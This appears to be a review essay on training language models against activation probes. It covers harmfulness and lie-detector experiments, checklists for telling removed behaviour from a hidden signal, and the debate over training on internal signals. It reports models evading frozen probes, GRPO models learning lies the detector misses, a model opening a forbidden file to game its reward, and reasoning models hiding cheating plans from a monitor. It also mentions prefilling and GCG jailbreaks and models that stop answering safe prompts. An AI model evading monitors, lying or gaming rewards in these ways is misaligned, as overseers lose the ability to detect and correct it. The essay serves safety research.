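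A shift of this kind is also the easiest change for training to make. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an online essay in favour of training on internal signals, points out that large circuits take a long time to change, while a single representation is very easy to rotate.

Using more frozen probes doesn't stop training from getting past them. Each activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, so for any 16 linear probes with linearly independent weight vectors, some vector d satisfies w·d = −1 for every weight vector w. Adding a large enough multiple of d to every activation takes all 16 scores below −1. The 16 probes that the researchers froze were non-linear, which makes them harder to analyse, but training got past them too.

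### Why updating the probe changes behaviour

In the table, updating the probe changes only b, and that is enough to bring the loss back to 1.75, its value before the shift. Training could shift the activations again, but another probe update would offset that shift too, and the KL anchor penalizes repeated large changes to the model.

The loss stays low only if the model's answers to harmful requests produce activations like those of harmless text. Usually the simplest way to do this is to write something harmless. The gradient can change what the model writes because the layers above layer 19 compute the next word from the activations it is changing. If the activation at "bomb" becomes like those of harmless answers, those layers are more likely to produce text about cooking than about explosives.

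As the probe was updated to keep pace with the changing model, the angle between its original and updated weights grew to as much as 90°, far more than distillation rotated the harmfulness direction. So training did more than shift the activations by a constant. A monitor built before this kind of training can't be relied on to work afterwards without an update.

The probe could still miss harmful answers that the model writes itself, because the probe's updates use only the 1,500 BeaverTails answers. If training made the model represent its own harmful answers differently from those it reads, the probe could score them as harmless, and the updates wouldn't correct the error. The sharp fall in harmful help suggests that this didn't happen much within 50 steps, but longer training would give it more opportunity to happen.

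### Results on harmful requests

For each run, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness on JailbreakBench among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's ability. They tested it on 40 requests from a different benchmark, ClearHarm. The table gives the StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 (no usable harmful help) to 1. "Prefilled" means the reply already began with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide:". GCG adds an optimised string to the request. The sets of 16 are the non-linear ones. The last training method in each group fits a new probe from scratch after every step.

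| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefilled | Mistral, GCG | Llama, direct | Llama, prefilled | Llama, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| One probe, new each step | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
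| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 16 probes, new each step | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

With frozen probes, harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on direct and prefilled requests. Updating the probe, or fitting a new one each time, lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.27. This large effect appears in both models and with both kinds of probe.

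It is less clear whether one probe or 16 works better. On Llama, 16 updated probes score 0.05 on direct requests, against 0.22 for one updated probe (lower is better). With a new probe at every step the order reverses, and one probe scores 0.10 against 0.22 for 16. With only 40 requests, differences of about 0.1 can easily be noise.

Prefilling is the more informative of the two attacks. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09 on direct requests and 0.59 on prefilled ones, so its safety depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. Prefilling does not make the models trained against updated probes more harmful, probably because the probe scored every token of their answers during training.

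The GCG results show much less. On the two untrained models, the attack lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.52 and from 0.76 to 0.34. These models already comply with plain requests, and adding a string of 30 strange tokens mostly seems to make their answers worse, so an attacker would have no reason to use it. The researchers also say that neither attack took the probe into account, so the results don't establish how well the models would resist prompts designed with the probe in mind.

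Ability changed little on average, although the tests were small. On Mistral, the two runs with updated probes lost 3 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On Llama, both runs gained a point on MMLU but lost 7 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions. IFEval had 100 prompts, so a 7-point drop could be chance, but a small real loss is plausible because both runs dropped by the same amount.

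### The comparison with DPO

The researchers compared the methods on Mistral using the same BeaverTails pairs for each, with every pair containing a harmless and a harmful answer to the same request. With 500, 750 or 1,000 pairs, training against updated probes produced less harmful models than DPO at the same level of ability. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods were about equal. Both did better than two methods that push activations towards harmlessness while the model runs.

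DPO's best result in the table is on Llama under GCG, where it scored 0.03 with 750 pairs, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for the models trained against updated or newly fitted probes. But the same DPO model scored 0.52 on direct requests. The GCG result therefore has little practical value, because anyone who wanted harmful help from the model would leave out the GCG string.

The DPO results on Llama are generally weak, and more data didn't help. Harmfulness on direct requests was 0.52 with 750 pairs and 0.59 with 5,000. The original Llama's safety training had brought the same measure to 0.09, so training on text can clearly work better for this model. A stronger test would have compared the probe with fine-tuning on explicit refusals, the baseline *HARC* used.

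Even with the same number of pairs, the two methods also train on different data. Over 50 steps, training against a probe uses about 800 new answers that the model writes to requests from other datasets, while DPO learns only from the fixed pairs. Part of the probe method's advantage may come from training on the model's own current answers. Regardless of this comparison, the probe method has the practical benefit that its labelled examples needn't come in pairs. It can use answers to the BeaverTails prompts that have only harmful or only harmless answers, which DPO can't.

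### Honesty under pressure

The researchers used the same loop to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. They trained the probes on honest and dishonest answers from Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors, and summed the loss over 16 layers instead of using a single layer.

The evaluation used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which the model is first asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say otherwise. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. In one case, Qwen agreed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was real, but when a user demanded an article proving that it had never existed, the model invented suppressed documents and whistleblowers. After training, it replied that no credible evidence supported the claim.

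Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear probes. Scores on the three ability tests stayed close to their original levels.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the best of up to 30 checkpoints by its score on MASK and reported that same score. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on each score is almost 10 points either way, so the highest of many scores is partly luck. The gain of 16 points with one probe is the least certain. Gains of 23 and 28 points are harder to attribute to luck, but the differences among the three types of probe could be noise.

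The honest answers were coherent and relevant, unlike many of the answers in the harmfulness experiments. This is probably because Qwen already gives honest answers when it isn't under pressure, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The altered Llama and Mistral had no comparable tendency to refuse.

### What the models write instead of refusing

At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. A language model sorted the answers into categories, after simple rules had picked out the most obviously broken ones. Most of the safe answers fell into these groups:

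- The model reads the request as something harmless. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
- The model seems to comply but leaves out anything usable. A script for secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer called functions that don't exist.
- The model greets the request warmly and then gives safe advice. It called manipulating someone into suicide a "wonderful topic" before listing warning signs and ways to offer support.
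- The model changes the subject. A request about counterfeit money led to thoughts on the beauty of nature.
- The text breaks down. Asked for a way to post fake reviews, the model wrote one introductory sentence and then counted upwards from 1 to 61.

A large share of the answers were broken text, particularly on Mistral. StrongREJECT gives broken text the same low score as a clear refusal, because neither helps anyone do harm. So the scores of 0.01 for Mistral show that the model stopped giving harmful help, but not that it learned an acceptable way to respond.

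The training loss explains all of these answers. It penalises activations that look harmful but has no term for the quality of the reply. A recipe, a change of subject and a list of numbers all satisfy it equally well if their activations fall on the harmless side. The KL anchor doesn't prevent such replies because it doesn't cover harmful requests.

An earlier workshop version of the study was titled *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*. That title is generous, because a fajita recipe isn't a refusal in the usual sense if the user never learns that the model has declined. The workshop abstract says that the models don't refuse explicitly and instead reinterpret the request or move on to unrelated harmless content, but it doesn't mention broken text. The later version counts the responses in each category, reports the broken text and no longer has "refusals" in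 its title.

This matters most for people with legitimate requests. A security researcher who gets an explicit refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets a plausible script full of invented functions may waste an afternoon on it.

The study reports that over-refusal stayed at or below 6% on the 250 safe XSTest prompts, close to the original models' rates. But this measure counts only full and partial refusals. A model that reinterprets requests that seem harmful could do the same with a harmless question about killing a computer process, and a judge looking for refusals might count the answer as compliance. Checking whether the answers to safe prompts are correct and on topic would show whether this happens.

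Adding refusal examples to the training might fix much of this. The researchers suggest that their method could complement ordinary safety training, but they didn't try the two together.

### Removing the refusal direction, and ordinary fine-tuning

The researchers ran Heretic on the finished models to see whether removing the refusal direction would undo the training. The harmfulness score of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The scores of the four models trained against updated probes changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. Two of them had scored about 0.1 lower on the same requests in another evaluation, so changes this small are within the noise. Of the four models trained against a new probe at every step, three had scores that rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

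The updated-probe models withstand this attack, but it is a weak test of them. Heretic tries 200 versions of its edit and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals without changing the model too much. These models almost never refuse, so the search has almost no refusals to remove. An attacker could instead look for a direction that separates the fajita recipes from harmful answers, and nobody has reported whether the models would withstand that.

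Fine-tuning did far more damage. The researchers fine-tuned four of the Llama models on 400 conversations. Two of these models had been trained against updated probes and two against new probes at every step. When all 400 conversations were harmless, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against 16 updated probes, and the other three also lost their safety. The original Llama's harmfulness rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the original, ended up between 0.66 and 0.87.

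The researchers' tentative explanation is that each model is still the compliant Llama with a small adapter merged into it, and that further training easily overrides the adapter. If so, the weakness may come partly from the starting model, and a model that already refuses might keep more of what the probe adds. For now, a company that lets customers fine-tune a model couldn't rely on this protection, even if every customer meant well.

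### Whether a monitor would still catch the model

Some researchers object to training on internal signals because it could produce a model whose misconduct no probe can detect. To test this, the study trained new linear probes on the finished models. The table shows their AUROC on held-out examples, using the best layer in each case.

| Model | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
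|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The two properties are about as easy to read from the activations after training as before, even when the training is against non-linear probes. This rules out one bad outcome, in which training erases the difference between harmful and harmless text.

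However, the result depends on which texts the probes scored. The researchers took their labelled examples from BeaverTails and Liars' Bench, and they report no test on harmful or dishonest answers that the trained models wrote themselves. The AUROC therefore shows that a trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when someone else wrote it. A monitor has to recognise harm in the model's own answers, and the training loss pushed the activations for those answers towards the harmless side.

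A high AUROC after training also doesn't show that the behaviour improved, so monitorability and behaviour need separate tests. The refit probes did just as well on the models that had evaded a frozen probe, with AUROCs of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama in the single-probe runs. Those models still scored 0.61 and 0.53 for harmfulness.

The honesty figures of 0.98 and 0.99 are also limited because the labelled examples came from the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, while the study measured the change in behaviour on MASK. A probe could separate instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly and still miss some of the lies a model tells under pressure.

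The harmfulness probes are fairly weak monitors. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 catches about 23% of harmful text when its threshold flags 1% of harmless text. Training didn't cause this weakness, since the probes were no better beforehand, but the weakness limits what an operator gains from keeping harmfulness readable.

In one of the study's own examples, Llama wrote a harmless "bomb" recipe, and a refit probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers present this as evidence that harmfulness remains detectable. But it looks at least as much like the trigger-word problem that Wang and colleagues found, because the recipe contained no harm to detect.

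Testing directly how many of a model's own harmful answers a monitor catches would require little new material. Prefilling still gets some harmful answers out of the trained models, and the models that went through ordinary fine-tuning produce many. The test would score those answers with a probe fitted to the model before the attack, using a threshold set on the model's harmless answers.

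## Checking whether training removed the behaviour or hid the signal

A model's harmfulness score can fall during training because the model behaves better or because it evades the probe. The probe gives the same low reading in both cases, so developers have to measure the behaviour another way, such as with human readers, a text-only classifier, or a log of the model's actions. They also have to test the probes separately on texts with known labels.

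The table combines the two kinds of result. A probe "works" here if it still separates texts labelled harmful from those labelled harmless when the trained model processes them.

| Original probe | Held-out probe | Refit probe | If the behaviour is gone | If the behaviour is still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | Training succeeded, and the old monitor is still usable | Training was too weak, but monitors still catch the behaviour |
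| fails | works | works | Training succeeded but spoiled one probe | Evasion of one probe, which the held-out probe exposes |
| fails | fails | works | Training succeeded, but the operator needs a new monitor | Evasion that only a new probe exposes |
| fails | fails | fails | No linear probe would catch a relapse | The behaviour continues, and linear probes can't detect it |

The frozen-probe runs in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* belong in the last column because the models kept giving harmful help and a refit probe could still detect harmfulness.

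A probe can lose its accuracy even when training has removed the bad behaviour. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a model to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and a file that the model had been told not to open contained the exact number. The software logged every time the model opened the file, so the researchers could measure the behaviour without a probe. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Penalising the model with a probe's score brought the share close to zero, including when the gradient passed through the probe. In that case, the probe's accuracy (averaged over the two classes) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a refitted probe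 scored at least 0.97.

Held-out probes help detect a hidden signal because training pushes activations mainly along the direction of the probe it uses. Suppose two probes have weight vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.25. If every activation moves 4 units against the first probe's direction, the first probe's score falls by 4 and the second's by only 1. A larger or more complicated change can still make both probes unreliable.

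In the bottom row, a failed refit probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. In an image classifier, Fel and colleagues removed the difference between the average activations for land and water backgrounds. A refit linear probe then had an AUROC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later. So after a failed refit they would try a non-linear probe, then other layers, and finally a separate model that reads the text. The separate model can catch bad output but doesn't show what the trained model's activations contain.

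### Toxicity in a small model

Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested all three kinds of probe in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They used Gemma-3-1B without its usual alignment training, because the aligned version is rarely toxic. The model responded to toxic comments from online discussions. Each probe learned from 500 of these responses, using the average activation at layer 20 and labels from a toxicity text classifier.

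In the first experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. Either the text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes ranked the responses by toxicity. The least toxic became the preferred response in a DPO pair, and the most toxic the rejected one. In the second experiment, the model trained on the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might with unfiltered data. The training loss was the usual language-modelling loss plus a frozen probe's toxicity probability, and the gradient passed through the probe.

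The last three columns give AUROCs. Before training, 22% or 23% of responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
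| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity most, but it had an advantage because it also measured the result. Surprisingly, toxicity was harder to detect after training on the classifier's choices than after training on the probes' choices (last column), even though the classifier never reads activations.

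Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on pairs ranked by a probe helps preserve the features the probe reads, because those features separate the preferred response from the rejected one, whereas ranking pairs with a text classifier wouldn't have this effect. The weakness of this explanation is that DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of the two texts, so the model never receives the score from the probe or the classifier used to rank them. Pairs ranked by a probe may still differ more clearly in ways the model already represents, which would support a weaker version of the explanation.

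The differences in AUROC may also need little explanation. Each result comes from one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts. With 11 toxic responses out of 100, an AUROC of 0.77 has a margin of error of about ±0.17, a range that includes the single probe's 0.926 but not the 0.992 with ten probes. The text classifier may also have removed the clearest cases of toxicity and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to classify. The study did not include a DPO run on randomly ranked pairs, so we can't tell how much preference training alone affects detection.

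The small samples make the change in behaviour uncertain too. A fall from 23 toxic responses to 14 or 15 would happen by chance about 10% to 15% of the time if the samples were independent.

The supervised results are weaker still. The penalty made a difference of three responses in 100, and a preliminary experiment with ten probes and the same penalty weight gave 37% instead of 35%. Most of the toxicity introduced by the training data remained. The single training probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without the penalty, while the refit probe did at least as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic responses, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This experiment therefore fits the top row of the last column, where training is too weak but the monitors still work.

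They also say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic processing or only the toxic output. This matters little for toxicity, because the text itself does the harm and anyone can read it. Lies are a harder case, because a reader may have no way to check them.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that similar training can produce either an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations in which the model receives background facts and a question. Each question is paired with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations, and the background says the app showed unsuitable content to underage users.

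The training simulates people who prefer a lie unless something warns them:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the conversations to detect lies, using the middle layer's activation at the answer's last token.
2. Run it on the rest. A lie that the probe misses is worth 2, the truth is worth 1, and a lie that the probe catches is worth −1.
3. Turn these values into preferences between the two answers. The formula makes a simulated labeller prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time (the paper gives 5% for the second figure).
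4. Train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preferences, either with DPO or with GRPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A separate reward model, trained on the preferences, gives the scores.

GPT-4o then judged, without using the probe, whether the trained model's answers contradicted the background facts. Its judgements agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

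If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, so telling the truth is worth more when t is above one third. With a probe that catches 70% of lies, the average lie is worth −0.1 and telling the truth is worth 1, so honesty looks like a much better strategy.

But a model trained with GRPO can earn more than the average reward for a lie. It tries several answers to each question, so training can find the kinds of lie that the probe tends to miss, which earn a reward of 2. When the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, the GRPO models lied in over 85% of their answers. With better probes, the models were mostly honest, apparently because missed lies were too rare for the reward model to learn the pattern.

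DPO was much safer, with models lying in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. The share rose gradually as the probe got worse. DPO trains on two fixed answers per question, so the model can't learn by trial and error which lies the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave also found that a reward model with access to the true values generally led to more lying, so a more capable reward model can make the problem worse.

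The KL anchor mattered most with a mediocre probe. When the probe caught about 70% of lies and the anchor's weight was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. As the weight increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the weight made much less difference. The anchor works partly because it keeps the model close to a starting model that is already fairly honest, so it would do less for a model that lied to begin with.

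The right threshold for training may differ from the one for a live service. A threshold that flagged 0.1% of truthful answers caught 68% of lies, while one that flagged 1% caught 91%. An operator worried about false alarms would choose the 0.1% threshold, but GRPO training with thresholds in that range produced models that lied.

The full range of scores showed signs of lying that the threshold missed. One GRPO model, trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. The scores of an honest GRPO model closely matched those of truthful answers in the dataset.

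The probe always read the original model's activations, so the lies escaped detection because of their wording, not because training had changed the model's activations.

### Using the score as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also used probes as a reward without backpropagating through them. It trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro check each claim with web searches was expensive, so the researchers trained probes to imitate Gemini's grades. The reward was the probes' scores multiplied by ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic. Computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

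The probes read a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the new text, so the score depended only on the text. Suppose a harmful reply scores 2 and a harmless one scores −2. These scores stay the same however the trained model's activations shift, so training can lower the average only by changing what the model writes. If the share of harmful replies falls from 80% to 20%, the average falls from 1.2 to −1.2.

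Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this reduction depends on probes that also run while the model is in use. Inserting corrections into an answer as the model writes it accounts for 35 points, and the success of the corrections themselves accounts for another 13. Only 10 points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims without corrections. It made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, so the probes and the evaluation may share some of its mistakes.

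The team also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rate was about the same as with the frozen copy. This suggests that the original probes still worked after training, though the test used a single run.

Fel and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They trained the same kinds of Mistral and Llama models as the Zurich and Tübingen group, using either that group's loss or a reward from a frozen copy. They measured harmfulness by the StrongREJECT score on ClearHarm. The safe prompts came from XSTest and were not used to choose the final model.

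| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | gradient through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | none | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama | gradient through the probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama | reward from a frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

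The reward reduced harm much further and left the original probe almost intact, but it also made Mistral stop answering about a quarter of the safe prompts it had answered before. Fel and colleagues describe this effect as "a few more refusals", which fits Llama better. The gradient method also did worse here than in the original study, where comparable runs scored between 0.06 and 0.22, so the gap in harmfulness may partly reflect how each team tuned the method and chose its models.

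The two methods in the table also used different directions, so their effects on the probe need a closer comparison. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. In another test, adding the direct loss to otherwise unchanged training lowered the AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These are single runs, but the pattern is consistent. Probes refit after training through the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

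Keeping the gradient out of the probe protects its ability to read activations, but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cundy and Gleave's detector received no gradient and read activations only from the original model, yet many of their models learned to lie. In longer runs by Fel and colleagues, training on the reward led to long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which score as harmless but are unhelpful.

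### Signals that move without a probe in training

A probe can also fail after training that never used it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about whether a statement followed from given rules. The model could earn a reward for answering "yes" without a proof, but "no" earned a reward only if a program accepted the model's evidence. In some runs, the model ended up answering "yes" to most puzzles whose correct answer was "no".

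They applied a probe from before training to ten of these models. It still ranked the two kinds of puzzle well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose right answer was "no". If the probe had been part of the training, these errors would have looked like evasion. In models that ended up honest, the original threshold still gave 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

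The signal can also stay the same while the behaviour gets worse. Google's *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless content. Across 14 models, some changes to safety training collapsed this separation and others rotated the refusal direction. But one fine-tuned model kept both the separation and the direction while complying with 97% of harmful requests, so a scan of its activations alone would have missed the problem.

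Ordinary updates often make probes less reliable as well. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied frozen probes to two models after routine changes. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, while quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, did so in about 2%. Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss. A probe's threshold can also become unsuitable while its AUROC stays stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a public update. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose to 15.12%, although no AUROC in their 18 main comparisons changed by more than 0.0058.

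A rotated direction also doesn't show that a probe was involved in training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that reinforcement learning without a probe in the loss rotated a probe's direction by about 63° in a very small model, while a new probe still separated the classes perfectly. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness direction rotated by a similar amount, up to 62°, when they trained through a probe.

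A refit probe can lose accuracy even when training didn't use a probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe scored 0.864 before the model was trained on a coding reward. After training, the frozen probe scored 0.714 and a refit probe scored 0.792.

Researchers can separate these effects by comparing the model with a control trained on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the probe's signal. The difference between the two models shows what the probe added. In Wehner and Fritz's supervised experiment, the control's AUROC was 0.974 and the single-probe model's was 0.942, a difference of 0.032 that could easily be noise. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment, the control stayed at 0.87 while training through the probe brought the AUROC down to 0.64 or lower, a loss of at least 0.23 that ordinary drift can't explain.

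A refit probe can also differ from the original because its training examples led it to a different feature, not only because the activations changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared two versions of a prompt under which a model deceived a rival almost equally often, about 80% of the time. Probes were refit on examples where the model had no reason to deceive, then tested on the deceptive cases. The AUROC was 0.998 for one version and 0.080 for the other. In honest examples, what the model says matches what is true, so a probe can learn either one. If it learns what the model says, it ranks true and false backwards when the model lies.

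### A checklist

These checks are for ordinary training, since a determined opponent can defeat monitors that read activations.

1. Choose the behavioural test before training, and use a judge that neither labels the probe's data nor supplies the reward. Plan for enough prompts. Telling a toxicity rate of 11% from one of 15% takes about 1,100 prompts per model.

2. Set aside several held-out probes trained on different examples, and check that their directions differ from the training probe's. Keep a set of labelled texts that no probe has trained on.

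3. Train a control without the probe's signal. If the probe ranks pairs for DPO, the control should use randomly ranked pairs. Run each version with at least three random seeds.

4. Test the finished model on new harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary tasks. Read a sample of the replies, because broken text and lectures can both get good safety scores.

5. Run the labelled texts through the original model, the control and the trained model. For the original and held-out probes, report the AUROC and also the false positive and false negative rates at the old threshold. If only the threshold has failed, reset it on harmless prompts.

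6. Refit a probe on the trained model, and include examples where the model's statement and the truth differ. Test it on a different dataset and on the trained model's own bad replies. With 100 bad replies and 800 good ones, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.90 is about ±0.04.

7. If the refit probe fails, compare it with one refit on the control. Then try a non-linear probe and other layers. Until one of them works, rely on a monitor that reads the text.

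8. Plot the scores of the model's replies next to those of known good and bad replies. A cluster just below the threshold calls for a closer look, even if the probe flags nothing.

9. Repeat the tests during long runs and after every later update. After 400 updates through the probe, Fel and colleagues' original Mistral probe had an AUROC of 0.30, which means that it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

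## The dispute over training on internal signals

Some researchers think developers shouldn't train a model on internal signals at all, however well they check the model afterwards. The best-known name for the practice comes from the title of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on what interpretability tools such as probes show about that process.

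### The argument and its evidence

The argument combines four claims:

1. Penalising a model when a detector fires rewards it for dropping the bad behaviour, but also for hiding that behaviour from the detector.
2. With enough training, the model will find a way to hide it.
3. Developers need the detector to see what the model is doing, so losing it costs more than the training gains.
4. Training only on outputs leaves the detector intact.

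Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Mowshowitz's essay responded to later evidence from OpenAI, which concerned written reasoning rather than probes. OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. A second language model read the reasoning and lowered the reward when it found a plan to cheat. Early in training this helped, since the model became more capable and cheated no more than it would have otherwise. Later it kept cheating without writing down the plan. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that the penalty left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

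The set-up made hiding unusually easy, because the monitor saw the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) but not its actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post about which signals developers can safely train on, relays this objection. A monitor that also saw the code might have made honest work the easier option.

Written reasoning also differs from activations in that no reader can find a plan the text no longer mentions, while a developer whose probe has failed can fit another to the same activations. Applying OpenAI's result to probes is therefore a prediction, and it has turned out partly right. Models did evade frozen probes, but Mowshowitz also expected that updating the monitor during training would matter little, and in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments it made a very large difference.

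Mowshowitz warns that the rule is hard to follow even for a developer who never puts the monitor's score in the loss. If a monitor reveals some loopholes in the training tasks and developers close them, the remaining loopholes are the ones the monitor misses, so further training favours cheating that it can't detect. OpenAI also raised this possibility, but had found no evidence of the effect.

### Nanda's case for research

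Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that all training for good behaviour puts pressure on some imperfect measure of it, and that only experiments can show which measures stay reliable under that pressure. He rejects the idea that outputs are safe to train on and internals aren't. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) supports part of his argument, finding that models trained only on their outputs can still learn to obscure their reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to reason in a safe-looking way as well. And because the answer follows from the reasoning, innocent-looking reasoning makes a safe answer more likely, so training reinforces that kind of reasoning.

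Nanda also doubts that developers would lose so much by training on internal signals. In a reply quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Nanda points out that interpretability includes many tools, and that non-linear probes may still work when linear ones fail. The reply adds that nobody has shown internals to be important for anything yet, except in probes that catch misuse. That exception matters a great deal for harmfulness, because companies run those probes in live services.

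Training on internal signals could help because some goals are easier to specify through a model's internals than through its text. One such goal is for the model to behave well for the right reasons rather than only because it is being watched.

Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe while the model trains than about using a frozen one, because retraining could produce a model that no probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen group found no sign of this with its refit probes, at least on text that the trained models hadn't written.

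Bronson Schoen, quoted in the same post, thinks Nanda's comparison with outputs misses the main point, the need to keep a detector in reserve. If training makes the output unreliable as evidence, developers can check the reasoning that preceded it, and if that fails they can check the activations. Once they train on the activations, they have nothing earlier to check. Schoen also expects laboratories to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already proved that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that such proof would be easy to produce and that finding out how dangerous the method is should be a research priority.

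Schoen and Nanda are partly arguing about different things. Schoen worries about what companies will do with a technique that seems to work, while Nanda is defending the research needed to find out whether it works.

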